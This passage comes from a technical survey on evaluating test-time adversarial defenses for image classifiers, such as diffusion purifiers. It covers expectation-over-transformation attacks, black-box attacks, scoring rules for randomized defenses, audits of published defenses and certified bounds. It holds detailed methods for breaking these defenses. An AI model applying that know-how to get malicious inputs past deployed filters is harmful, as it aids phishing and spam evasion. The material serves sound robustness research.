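Some attacks use no gradient. They only submit images to the defense and read its output. Square, from 2020, needs the classifier's scores. It picks a random square patch, moves its pixels up or down to the limit of the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The patches get smaller as the attack goes on.

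RayS, also from 2020, needs only the predicted label. It moves every pixel by the same amount, either up or down, and searches for the pattern of directions that reaches a wrong label at the shortest distance. To improve a pattern, it reverses the direction of a block of pixels and makes one query at the best distance so far. If the label is still correct, it drops the new pattern. Otherwise it uses binary search to find the shorter distance. The attack succeeds once the distance is within the budget.

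Square and RayS don't use derivatives, so underflow, rounding steps and solver errors in the backward pass can't affect them. That is how Square fooled the unconverged equilibrium network after PGD with the implicit gradient had failed. But Square still needs scores that change as the image gets closer to an error. The anti-adversary defense flattens those scores, so Croce and colleagues used RayS against it.

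Random defenses are harder for Square and RayS to break. Li and colleagues gave each attack 5,000 search steps against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.53% under Square and 90.92% under RayS, compared with 42.2% under their gradient attack. Square and RayS cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 2.44% and 6.64%, so they were working properly. One likely cause is that DiffPure draws new noise for every query, so a patch can seem to help by luck. The purifier may also erase most of the patches. Li and colleagues reasonably take such results as a practical advantage against attackers who can't see the model, but the results don't show how robust DiffPure is in the worst case. Lee and Kim report a similar gap for their own purifier, which had 89.38% accuracy under Square and 55.82% under PGD with a surrogate.

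Queries are also slow when each one requires a full run of the loop. Li and colleagues measured 4.42 seconds per image for DiffPure with 100 steps on an RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, an attack with 5,000 queries per image takes about six hours for one image and 131 days for 512 images. With five denoising steps, the 512-image test takes about a week. Processing images in batches would shorten these times.

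The gradient attack takes more computation than Square. It runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image in the forward pass alone, and recomputation and the backward pass bring the total to the equivalent of about 1.6 million runs. Square's 5,000 queries take 500,000 runs. But if Square averaged each query over 20 noise draws, as the gradient attack does, it would need 10 million.

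## Random loops and expectation over randomness

A purifier that draws fresh noise on every run also returns a different gradient each time. The attacker can't know which noise the defense will draw when it classifies the finished image, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used it to break randomized defenses in 2018, and it has been the usual method since.

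### The expected loss

Let $\omega$ stand for all the random numbers that the defense draws for one classification, and let $f(x, \omega)$ be its output. The attacker wants an image that does badly on average over the draws:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[L(f(x+\delta, \omega),\, y)\right].$$

If the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can run the defense $N$ times with independent draws, backpropagate through each run, and take the mean:

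$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega[L] = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\nabla_x L] \approx \hat g_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(x,\omega_i),\, y).$$

The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the loss gradients if the distribution of $\omega$ doesn't depend on the image, the loss is differentiable at $x$ for almost every $\omega$, and the loss near $x$ changes no faster than some rate $M(\omega)$ with a finite average. A diffusion purifier with a smooth denoiser normally meets these conditions.

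Jumps can violate the last condition. Suppose the output is 1 if $x + \omega > 0$ and 0 otherwise, with $\omega$ uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For small $x$ the average output is $x + 0.5$, which has slope 1, but the derivative of each run is 0, so averaging the derivatives over a million runs still gives 0. The original Langevin purifier has the same problem at its kinks.

Stochastic activation pruning violates the first condition. It drops each value in a layer with a probability that depends on the value's size, so the image affects the probability of each draw. The exact gradient then contains an extra term, $\mathbb{E}_\omega[L\,\nabla_x \log p(\omega; x)]$, where $p$ is the probability of the draws. Athalye and colleagues summed ordinary gradients without this term and still broke the defense.

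An image can also have a high expected loss without a high chance of error, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and one run with a very high loss can outweigh many with low losses. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 in nine runs and 0.000001 in the tenth, the tenth run accounts for 94% of the total loss. The attack may therefore settle on an image that is misclassified with very high loss in a few runs instead of one that is misclassified in most.

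### How many samples

The runs are independent, so if one run's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ at some pixel, the average over $N$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Each averaged gradient takes $N$ forward and backward passes through all $T$ steps of the loop. In an expanding loop, $\sigma^2$ can grow exponentially with $T$.

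PGD needs only the sign of the average gradient. The table is for a pixel where the noise in a single run is ten times the true gradient. It assumes normally distributed errors and a loop of 100 steps.

| Samples $N$ | Chance that the sign is right | Forward steps per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100 |
| 10 | 62% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 67% | 2,000 |
| 128 | 87% | 12,800 |
| 200 | 92% | 20,000 |

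With one sample, PGD moves this pixel almost at random. With 20 samples, it makes about a third of the progress it would make with the exact gradient, because wrong moves cancel some of the right ones. An attack with too few samples and steps ends before it reaches a harmful image, and the evaluator counts the original image as robust. Extra PGD steps can partly replace extra samples, since each step draws new noise.

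In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked four diffusion purifiers with 20 steps of PGD, once with one sample per gradient and once with ten. With ten samples, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%. The other two each lost between 12 and 13 points. The benefit of more samples eventually runs out, as Li and colleagues found when they went from 20 samples to 40 in their checkpointed attack on DiffPure.

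Even 20 samples make experiments slow. Lee and Kim estimate that one test with 200 PGD steps, 20 samples and 30 denoising steps takes almost ten days on an A100 graphics card.

### Replaying the noise and fixing the seed

Different runs need different random draws, but the backward pass of each run has to use the same draws as its forward pass. Suppose a defense multiplies its input $x$ by a random $a$, which is 1 or −1, and the loss is the square of the result. The loss is always $x^2$, so its derivative is $2x$. Backpropagation computes $2ax$ and multiplies it by $a$, which gives $2x$. If the backward pass draws a new value $a'$, the result is $2aa'x$, which is $2x$ half the time and $-2x$ the other half. The average is zero, so more samples only bring the estimate closer to zero. Plain diffusion purifiers avoid this problem if the attacker has stored every state, but some guided ones do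 not (see the section on checkpointing).

An evaluator can also make the defense deterministic by fixing the random seed, so that it makes the same draws during the attack and in the final test. If PGD still fails, either the defense is robust without its randomness or the gradient is faulty, and taking more samples won't help. If PGD succeeds with fixed draws but fails with fresh ones, either the attack needs more samples or the randomness offers some real protection.

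Croce and colleagues ran this test on the defense by Mao and colleagues. Robust accuracy was 58.4% with 16 samples per gradient and 56.4% with a fixed seed and no averaging, so randomness contributed about two points.

A white-box attacker doesn't know the defense's random draws, so the fixed-seed result is a diagnostic, not a measure of robustness. An attack that trains on a few fixed draws also tends to overfit to them. One ImageNet defense from 2018 enlarges each image to a random size and pads it at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs.

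### Two changes at once in the ADP result

ADP, the purifier that Yoon and colleagues published in 2021, adds Gaussian noise to the image and then takes about ten denoising steps without further noise. It does this ten times and averages the class probabilities. For a defense like this, the attacker should average the probabilities before computing the loss, since the defense picks the label from that average.

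Croce and colleagues cut ADP's robust accuracy from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%, but they changed both the gradient and the amount of averaging, so their result alone can't show which change mattered.

Lee and Kim help to separate them, because they used 20 samples in both of their attacks on ADP, and direct gradients still left only half as much accuracy as BPDA. Their direct attack took 200 steps and the BPDA attack 100, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, so most of the drop must come from the gradient. Their 20 samples also did as well as Croce and colleagues' 200, probably because 200 steps of 20 samples use more gradients in total than ten steps of 200.

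### AutoAttack on a noisy target

Lee and Kim found that plain PGD was stronger than AutoAttack against purifiers, although AutoAttack is usually stronger. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for random defenses. With 20 samples per gradient and a budget of 8/255, DiffPure had 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. ADP had 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD.

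Lee and Kim did not test what caused the gap, though several causes are likely. AutoAttack ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200. AutoAttack also adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has risen, and noise in the loss makes those adjustments unreliable. Probably most important, it stops attacking an image once it has seen a wrong label. Suppose the current image is misclassified on one random pass in ten. An attack that checks one pass per step will almost certainly see a wrong label within 100 steps and stop, but a fresh pass will then give the correct label nine times out of ten. PGD with a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss. This explanation fits another of Lee and Kim's results, that the gap between the attacks grew as the purifier added more noise.

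AutoAttack can still work against random defenses. Kassis and colleagues used it with DiffGrad's corrected gradients and cut DiffPure's accuracy on a single final pass to 48.05%. This is about one percentage point from Lee and Kim's PGD result, although the two teams used different numbers of test images. On GDMP, the same attack left 19.53% accuracy, compared with 24.53% for the earlier attack through a shorter surrogate.

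### One pass, ten passes or a vote

A randomized defense can label the same attacked image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores each image. The evaluator can test the final image once (single evaluation), count any wrong label in $N$ passes as a success for the attack (worst-of-$N$), or take a majority vote over the labels of $N$ purified copies.

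If each pass fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ passes is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$ and $N = 10$, this is 0.65. In the table, a majority vote fails if at least six of ten labels are wrong.

| Chance that one pass fails | Worst-of-ten fails | Majority vote of ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
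| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | almost always | 85% |

The right rule depends on the use. Someone trying to get a phishing message past a filter can send it repeatedly and needs only one success. Testing each image once doesn't measure that risk. One pass is weak evidence about a single image, but over 512 images it estimates the average chance of failure to within about two percentage points. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that attackers' ability to retry makes single evaluation statistically invalid.

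In Kassis and colleagues' AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% under worst-of-ten and 39.45% under majority vote. So for 57 of the 256 images, the attack caused misclassification in some runs but not in most. On ImageNet at 4/255, with one of the classifiers, the figures were 12.11% and 29.69%.

The worst-of-ten rule is harsher than its name suggests, because it checks ten passes after every attack step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 1,000 passes per image. An image with a 0.1% chance of failing each pass would fail at least once in 1,000 passes 63% of the time, even if the attack had no effect. On clean images, DiffPure had 89.06% accuracy under worst-of-ten and 91.02% under majority vote, so ten passes alone lower accuracy only slightly. A fairer control would also run clean images through 1,000 passes.

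Voting or averaging helps mainly against retries. Lee and Kim averaged DiffPure-style predictions over several purified copies and found that this raised clean accuracy (by 8.17 points with 40 copies and strong noise) but left robust accuracy about the same as with one copy. This makes sense because an EOT attack already targets the average. Classification time also grows with the number of copies.

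### Does randomness itself protect?

Randomness can in principle protect a model. Suppose a defense is vulnerable in one of ten directions, chosen afresh for every pass, and the attacker's budget covers only one direction. The attack always works if the attacker knows which direction was drawn, but otherwise it works one time in ten, and no gradient can improve on that. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 65%. Taking a majority vote over several passes makes the protection nearly complete.

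Liu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers mostly work like this. When they gave the attacker the exact noise the defense would use in the final test, extending the fixed-seed test to the whole purifier, DiffPure-style defenses lost most of their robustness. When they revealed only the noise the purifier adds at the start, a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising lost almost all its robustness, while one that does add fresh noise kept a good part of it. They conclude that the denoiser is poor at removing attacks, and that randomness keeps the attacker from finding the most damaging direction.

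Their experiment shows that the denoiser can't remove a perturbation that the attacker has fitted to known noise. It doesn't show how much protection remains when the attacker doesn't know the noise, because that depends on the strength of the ordinary EOT attack. When Kassis and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' test with DiffGrad, DiffPure lost a further 25 points, so part of the apparent effect of randomness came from a faulty gradient.

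Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack through the purifier steers the denoising process towards images the classifier gets wrong. This result describes what an EOT attack optimizes but sets no lower limit on how often the attack succeeds. They themselves attribute the accuracy that remains under majority vote to randomness, so the two teams disagree less than their papers suggest.

Liu and colleagues' idea of defending purifiers by increasing the variance of attack gradients is harder to accept. With ten times the variance, an attacker needs ten times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well, but the same adversarial images still exist. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defense doesn't become more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Randomness protects against an attacker with enough time only if the expected loss stays low for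 every perturbation within the budget.

### TARO and the low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues also built a low-frequency attack that spreads smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It limits these changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, rather than with a norm bound. The attack left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy under majority vote, but this figure can't be compared directly with results at a budget of 8/255.

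*TARO*, by Wesego and Rooshenas (May 2026), presents a purifier meant to withstand this attack. TARO-2 repeatedly makes lightly and heavily noised copies of the image, denoises them, and moves the image towards a combination of the results. A hybrid version, TARO-2-AA, also uses a network trained on adversarial perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient.

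| Attack | Gradient through the loop | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 15 samples | replaced by a simpler function | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| PGD, 20 samples | one-step approximation | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, 128 images | all steps | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack, 20 samples | not stated | not reported | 90.10% |

The main results come from the one-step approximation, which barely did better than BPDA against TARO-2. Differentiating all the steps lowered TARO-2's accuracy by a further 17 points, far more than chance would explain with 128 images. The designers knew how much the full gradient can matter. They had attacked CLIPure, another purifier that optimizes the image, and keeping the second derivatives cut the accuracy of its two versions from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

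One feature of TARO could block gradients. Each step treats the combined target as a constant, although it depends on the attacked image. When the target wasn't treated as a constant, TARO-3, a version with three noise levels, had 87.13% accuracy instead of 88.57%. But this check used PGD with the one-step gradient, so it doesn't rule out a weakness that only the gradient through the full loop would reveal.

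TARO-2-AA looks much steadier, since it loses no robustness when the attack differentiates through every step. But that attack was AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found weaker than PGD against random purifiers, and the designers did not run PGD with the full gradient.

The claim about the low-frequency attack is based only on the hybrid, tested on 64 images in each of three trials. DiffPure had 0.0% in the same test, so the attack worked against at least that defense. Wesego and Rooshenas do not state whether the gradient went through all of TARO's steps, and they used 20 samples where Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10. They also built low-frequency images on DiffPure and transferred them to the hybrid, which kept 94.7%, but this is weak evidence because the images were never optimized against TARO. If the direct attack also used the one-step gradient, the 90.10% could be as inflated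 as TARO-2's 88.27%.

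## Telling robustness from a failed attack

AutoAttack failed on 112 of 128 images against the TARO hybrid, leaving it with 87.5% accuracy. An evaluator who concludes that those images are safe is making four assumptions, each of which a loop can violate: the gradient was correct, it was informative, the optimizer converged, and the attack averaged out the defense's randomness.

### What a failed attack assumes

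A gradient is correct if it equals the derivative of what the defense computes. Missing guidance terms, badly rebuilt states and unconverged fixed points all make it wrong, and a finite-difference test detects these errors. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates a coarser check, which flags an image if its gradient has length zero or the software returns an error. This check would catch the double-well loop after 600 steps, where the gradient underflows, but would miss a guided purifier whose gradient is large but wrong because it lacks the guidance terms.

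A correct gradient may describe the loss only over a tiny distance. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and flag the image if the loss changes by at least 10% on average. The logistic map should fail this test after ten iterations, because moving the input from 0.3 to 0.301 shifts the output by more than half its range. But the double well passes at an input of 0.02, because the output hardly changes nearby and the ridge is 20 times the sampling radius away. An evaluator should therefore also plot the loss along the attack direction, out to the full budget.

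Convergence is the assumption that evaluators of looping defenses are most tempted to leave unchecked, because each PGD step takes at least one full run of the loop. Pintor and colleagues record the best loss found so far and flag the attack if the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement. Doubling the number of steps is a simpler test.

An attack can also fail because of errors in the optimizer's code. One detector of adversarial images from 2019 runs its own attack loop and counts the steps needed to change the label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that its designers' PGD left out the sign function. On confident predictions, the gradient was often $10^{-5}$ or smaller, so the attack hardly changed the image. Pintor and colleagues tested one part of this detector with normalized gradients and 100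 steps instead of 50, and robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

For a randomized defense, the test is to average each gradient over more random draws until robust accuracy stops falling. ME-Net, a defense from 2019, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA without averaging, the kind of attack used in the ME-Net paper, left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 draws and reduced accuracy to 15%.

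Even if all four assumptions hold, the attack may be maximizing the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense that trains one detector per class and picks the class with the highest score, and at first they thought its designers had done everything right. But the designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every score equally, without changing the prediction. An attack that tried to raise each wrong class's score in turn above all the others lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

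The inference also depends on a local search finding an adversarial image whenever one exists. Mądry and colleagues supported this by restarting PGD many times on ordinary feedforward networks, so their evidence may not apply to defenses that loop.

### Five signs of a bad gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the gradient. All of them can occur in iterative defenses:

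- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. In an expanding loop, the gradient changes so much between nearby points that later steps can undo earlier ones, while a single jump at least keeps to one direction.
- An attack without gradients beats a white-box attack. Square did this on the unconverged equilibrium network.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success. This happened when Defense-GAN's designers unrolled its projection.
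- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed. This happens when a loop settles into a few fixed points and its gradient underflows to zero, although a border between classes lies within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD stays at the starting image whatever the budget.

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the evaluation, but their absence does little to show that it is sound. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case.

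The two-pixel averaging loop can pass all five tests and still be vulnerable. Suppose it runs for two steps on an image made of 1,536 such pairs, which matches the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Within a budget of $\epsilon$, identity BPDA raises the loss by $\epsilon$ per pair, while an attack using the exact gradient raises it by $2\epsilon$. If the label flips when the average rise reaches $1.5\epsilon$, BPDA fails even though an adversarial image exists. BPDA produces the same image with one step as with many, so the one-step attack is no better. It succeeds at a budget of $1.5\epsilon$, so a larger budget helps and an unlimited one always works. Random noise typically changes the loss by only about $0.02\epsilon$ per pair, too little to flip the label. If the evaluator's black-box test is a transfer attack from the undefended classifier, it produces the same images as BPDA and fails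 too. Square would probably find the weakness here, but it works poorly against purifiers that draw fresh noise on every run.

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They broke all thirteen defenses they selected from leading conferences, although nearly all the designers had tried attacks aimed at their own defense. Many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to the new one.

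The signs also don't measure how badly an evaluation overestimates robustness. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six published robust classifiers, and for every classifier the attacks failed on at least two of ten images. They call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to look for a better attack, but they don't show that one would lower accuracy much at the usual budget.

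### The nine-defense study

The study by Croce and colleagues, cited earlier for individual defenses, is the broadest test of these problems in defenses that iterate at inference. They chose nine recent defenses that either clean the input or adapt the model. Seven use an extra network, and three use randomness. They built a white-box attack for each defense and usually ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table lists the defenses from fastest to slowest, with inference time relative to the classifier alone. The perturbation budget is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

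| Defense | Inference time | Robust accuracy, original claim | Robust accuracy, re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Single-gradient-step purifier | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
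| ADP | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues' purifier | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Shi and colleagues' purifier | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Every original evaluation overestimated robustness. Five of the defenses were built on classifiers that were already robust, and none of the five was more robust than its classifier alone. Four were less robust, though three of those gaps are two points or less and could be chance. The evidence is stronger for AID-purifier, which lost about five points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

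The other four defenses started from weak classifiers and added some robustness. ADP added the most, but its 33.7% is still well below the 49.3% of the ordinary adversarially trained classifier in the AID-purifier row, and ADP takes 176 times as long to classify an input as its classifier does alone. Croce and colleagues did not choose the nine defenses at random, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for iterative defenses in general. They do show that a slow loop and a high reported score are weak evidence of robustness.

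Their recommendations extend the general guidance that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Transfer images from the undefended classifier and from other public models, keeping perturbations that raised the loss without causing an error.
2. Run black-box attacks such as Square and RayS, and check that the defense does better than its classifier alone.
3. Attack the full defense with a strong white-box method, using several losses and restarts.
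4. If the gradient fails, try BPDA with different substitutes for the backward pass, including gradients at intermediate states.
5. Average over randomness, or remove it by fixing the seed.
6. Build an attack specific to the defense, and expect it to beat the generic ones.

In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) cite the study's findings on computational demands and weak robustness. They propose changing only the classifier's last layer after training, so that classification takes no longer than before.

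### An order of work

Starting with transfer attacks makes sense for someone who wants to break a defense quickly. To interpret a failed attack, it is better to check the gradient first, because every later comparison depends on it. Pintor and colleagues also start with checks on the gradient and the loss, using only ten images, before they spend computing time on a full attack. For a loop, the work could go in this order:

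1. **Check the gradient numerically.** Use finite differences on a handful of images, including some from partway through an attack. A solver that converges on clean images may not converge on attacked ones.
2. **Vary the length of the defense.** Run it with, say, 5, 20 and 100 iterations, and build a new attack for each length. Record clean accuracy as well, because some purifiers stop working when they take too few steps.
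3. **Vary the length of the attack.** Keep the defense at its real length and change how many iterations the attack differentiates. Then raise the number of PGD steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling.
4. **Compare gradient methods.** Run full backpropagation, truncation, BPDA and, for a loop that converges, the implicit gradient.
5. **Try attacks that don't use the loop's gradient.** These include transfer from the classifier and from short versions of the loop, as well as Square and RayS.

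Varying the loop length used to build the attack separately from the loop length of the defense helps to distinguish a better defense from a worse gradient. Suppose robust accuracy rises from 40% to 60% as the defense grows from 5 to 100 iterations. The extra iterations may remove more of the attack, or they may spoil the gradient. The evaluator can build images on the 5-iteration version and test them on the 100-iteration one. If accuracy is 45%, the attack through all 100 iterations missed adversarial images that exist. If it is 80%, the question remains open, because images built on a different loop may transfer badly.

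The fourth step needs more than one budget, because an attack that is strongest at a small budget can be weaker than another at a larger one. Räber and colleagues found that one of their image-compression defenses resisted attacks that used gradients through its own computation but failed under BPDA and black-box attacks, which is typical of gradient masking. Another defense held up under all the attacks, and the true gradient gave the strongest or nearly the strongest of them. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA with a trained substitute sometimes beat the true gradient.

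If a crude method outperforms the gradient attack even though the gradient passed the numerical check, the fault probably lies in the loss landscape or the optimizer, not in the differentiation code. If the check failed, the evaluator should fix the gradient before interpreting the comparison.

A failed transfer attack in the last step is weak evidence for a defense that claims only moderate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore refute a claim of 80% robust accuracy but usually not one of 40%.

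Evaluators should then combine all the attacks image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. With $n$ images and a set of attacks $A$, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in A}\ c_i(a),$$

where $c_i(a)$ is 1 if the defense classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, both leave 50% accuracy, but the combined figure is 0%. For a larger version of SODEF, transferred images left 65.02% accuracy, and adding AutoAttack's successes reduced this to 64.20%. The designers had reported 71.28%, and the classifier alone had 66.56%.

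When a defense is random, trying many attacks gives it many chances to fail by bad luck. The evaluator should therefore choose the strongest attack for each image using one set of random draws and score that attack on fresh draws.

Recent guidance supports more standardization, but evaluators still need judgment. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable results to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy depends heavily on an attack's settings and code. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack is popular partly because of its fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. These help with ordinary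 classifiers, but a defense that loops may need a different gradient, which no AutoAttack setting supplies. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that no single procedure for detecting gradient masking covers deterministic models, random models and other kinds of system.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested how well AI agents could break defenses. Its strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defenses that resembled homework exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research code. Those results date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but human evaluators probably find real code harder to work with too.

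### Is an expensive gradient a protection?

Athalye and colleagues argue that a slower attack doesn't make a defense more robust, and they reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as capping an attack at fewer than several thousand iterations. Some designers, however, treat the difficulty of attacking a loop as part of the defense.

A defender can reasonably reply that ciphers also depend on attackers having limited computing power, since anyone with unlimited time could try every key. An attack on DiffPure with 100 iterations and ten random draws takes 28 minutes per image on an A100 graphics card. That is practical for someone who wants to get one valuable image past a filter, but a spammer with a million different images would need about 53 years on one card.

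Each extra bit in a cipher key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the user, but doubling the length of a defense's loop doubles the work for both attacker and defender. With checkpointing, one gradient takes about as much computation as four classifications, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step takes about as much as 8,000 classifications, however long the loop is. Most of that factor comes from the number of steps and random draws. Because the defender runs the loop on every image and attackers run it only for the images they attack, the defender uses more computation on the loop than all the attackers together if fewer than one image in 8,000 comes from such an attack.

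The computation needed for the best attack known can also fall without any change to the defense. Kassis and colleagues made their attack up to 41 times faster by running up to 128 random draws in parallel and stopping as soon as an attack succeeded. Lee and Kim's shorter surrogate loops reduced the computation further and lost only a few points of attack strength. A claim about how much computation an attack needs therefore has to be about the working attack that needs the least, not the one an evaluator ran. No one has proved a lower limit on that amount for these defenses.

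Limits on the number of attempts are a different kind of protection. A login system can block a user after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues note that attackers can resubmit spam or phishing messages as often as they like. Such limits mostly hinder attacks that query the deployed system, because a white-box attacker with a copy of the weights can build an adversarial image offline and submit it once.

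The computation an attack requires can still matter in a threat model that specifies the attacker's budget and the value of a success. Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could become a strength if it imposes even more computation on the attacker. Showing this would require measuring the computation used by both inference and the attack. Folding the result into robust accuracy would still be wrong, because robust accuracy describes whether adversarial images exist, not how much computation it takes to find them.

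### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label, so it doesn't depend on an attack succeeding. The share of images that are correctly labelled and certified for the whole perturbation budget is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the evaluator knows the true value approximately without relying on a gradient.

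A designer could derive a certificate from the loop. Suppose the input-injected loop from the section on contraction multiplies differences between states by at most $L = 0.9$ per step, and each step amplifies a change in the image by a factor of at most $b = 1$. The final state can then move by at most $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ times the length of the perturbation. The largest perturbation in a budget of 8/255 has length 1.74, so the state moves by at most 17.4. The label is certified if every state within that distance gives the same label. Such bounds tend to be loose because they assume the worst possible direction at every step, and they require proof that the step contracts everywhere.

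Randomized smoothing needs no such proof. Singh and colleagues describe it as a test-time defense that comes with a guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean length can change it. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of normally distributed values lies, measured from the mean. The proof treats the classifier as a black box. A purifier with thousands of chaotic, rounded or non-differentiable steps can stand behind the noise, and certifying it takes only forward passes.

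The guarantee takes a lot of compute, and the radius it covers is often small. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. Even 100,000 copies with the same label raise the radius only to 0.95, well short of the 1.74 needed to cover every perturbation in the usual budget. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for DiffPure, 1,000 copies take 74 minutes for one image, though batching shortens this. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

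The certificate covers the vote, not a single run of the purifier, so it doesn't apply to a defense that classifies each image once. Kassis and colleagues leave certified purifiers out of their evaluation because the guarantees hold only for small Euclidean perturbations, take thousands of samples per image, and don't cover larger changes that people still wouldn't notice. These are strong objections for deployment, but a certificate on a few hundred images is still useful for deciding whether an attack failed because of its gradient, even if it covers only a smaller budget.

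A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defenses with smooth changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard to see. The defense then gives the altered image a certificate for the wrong label. The proof remains valid because the original image's certificate doesn't cover the altered image.
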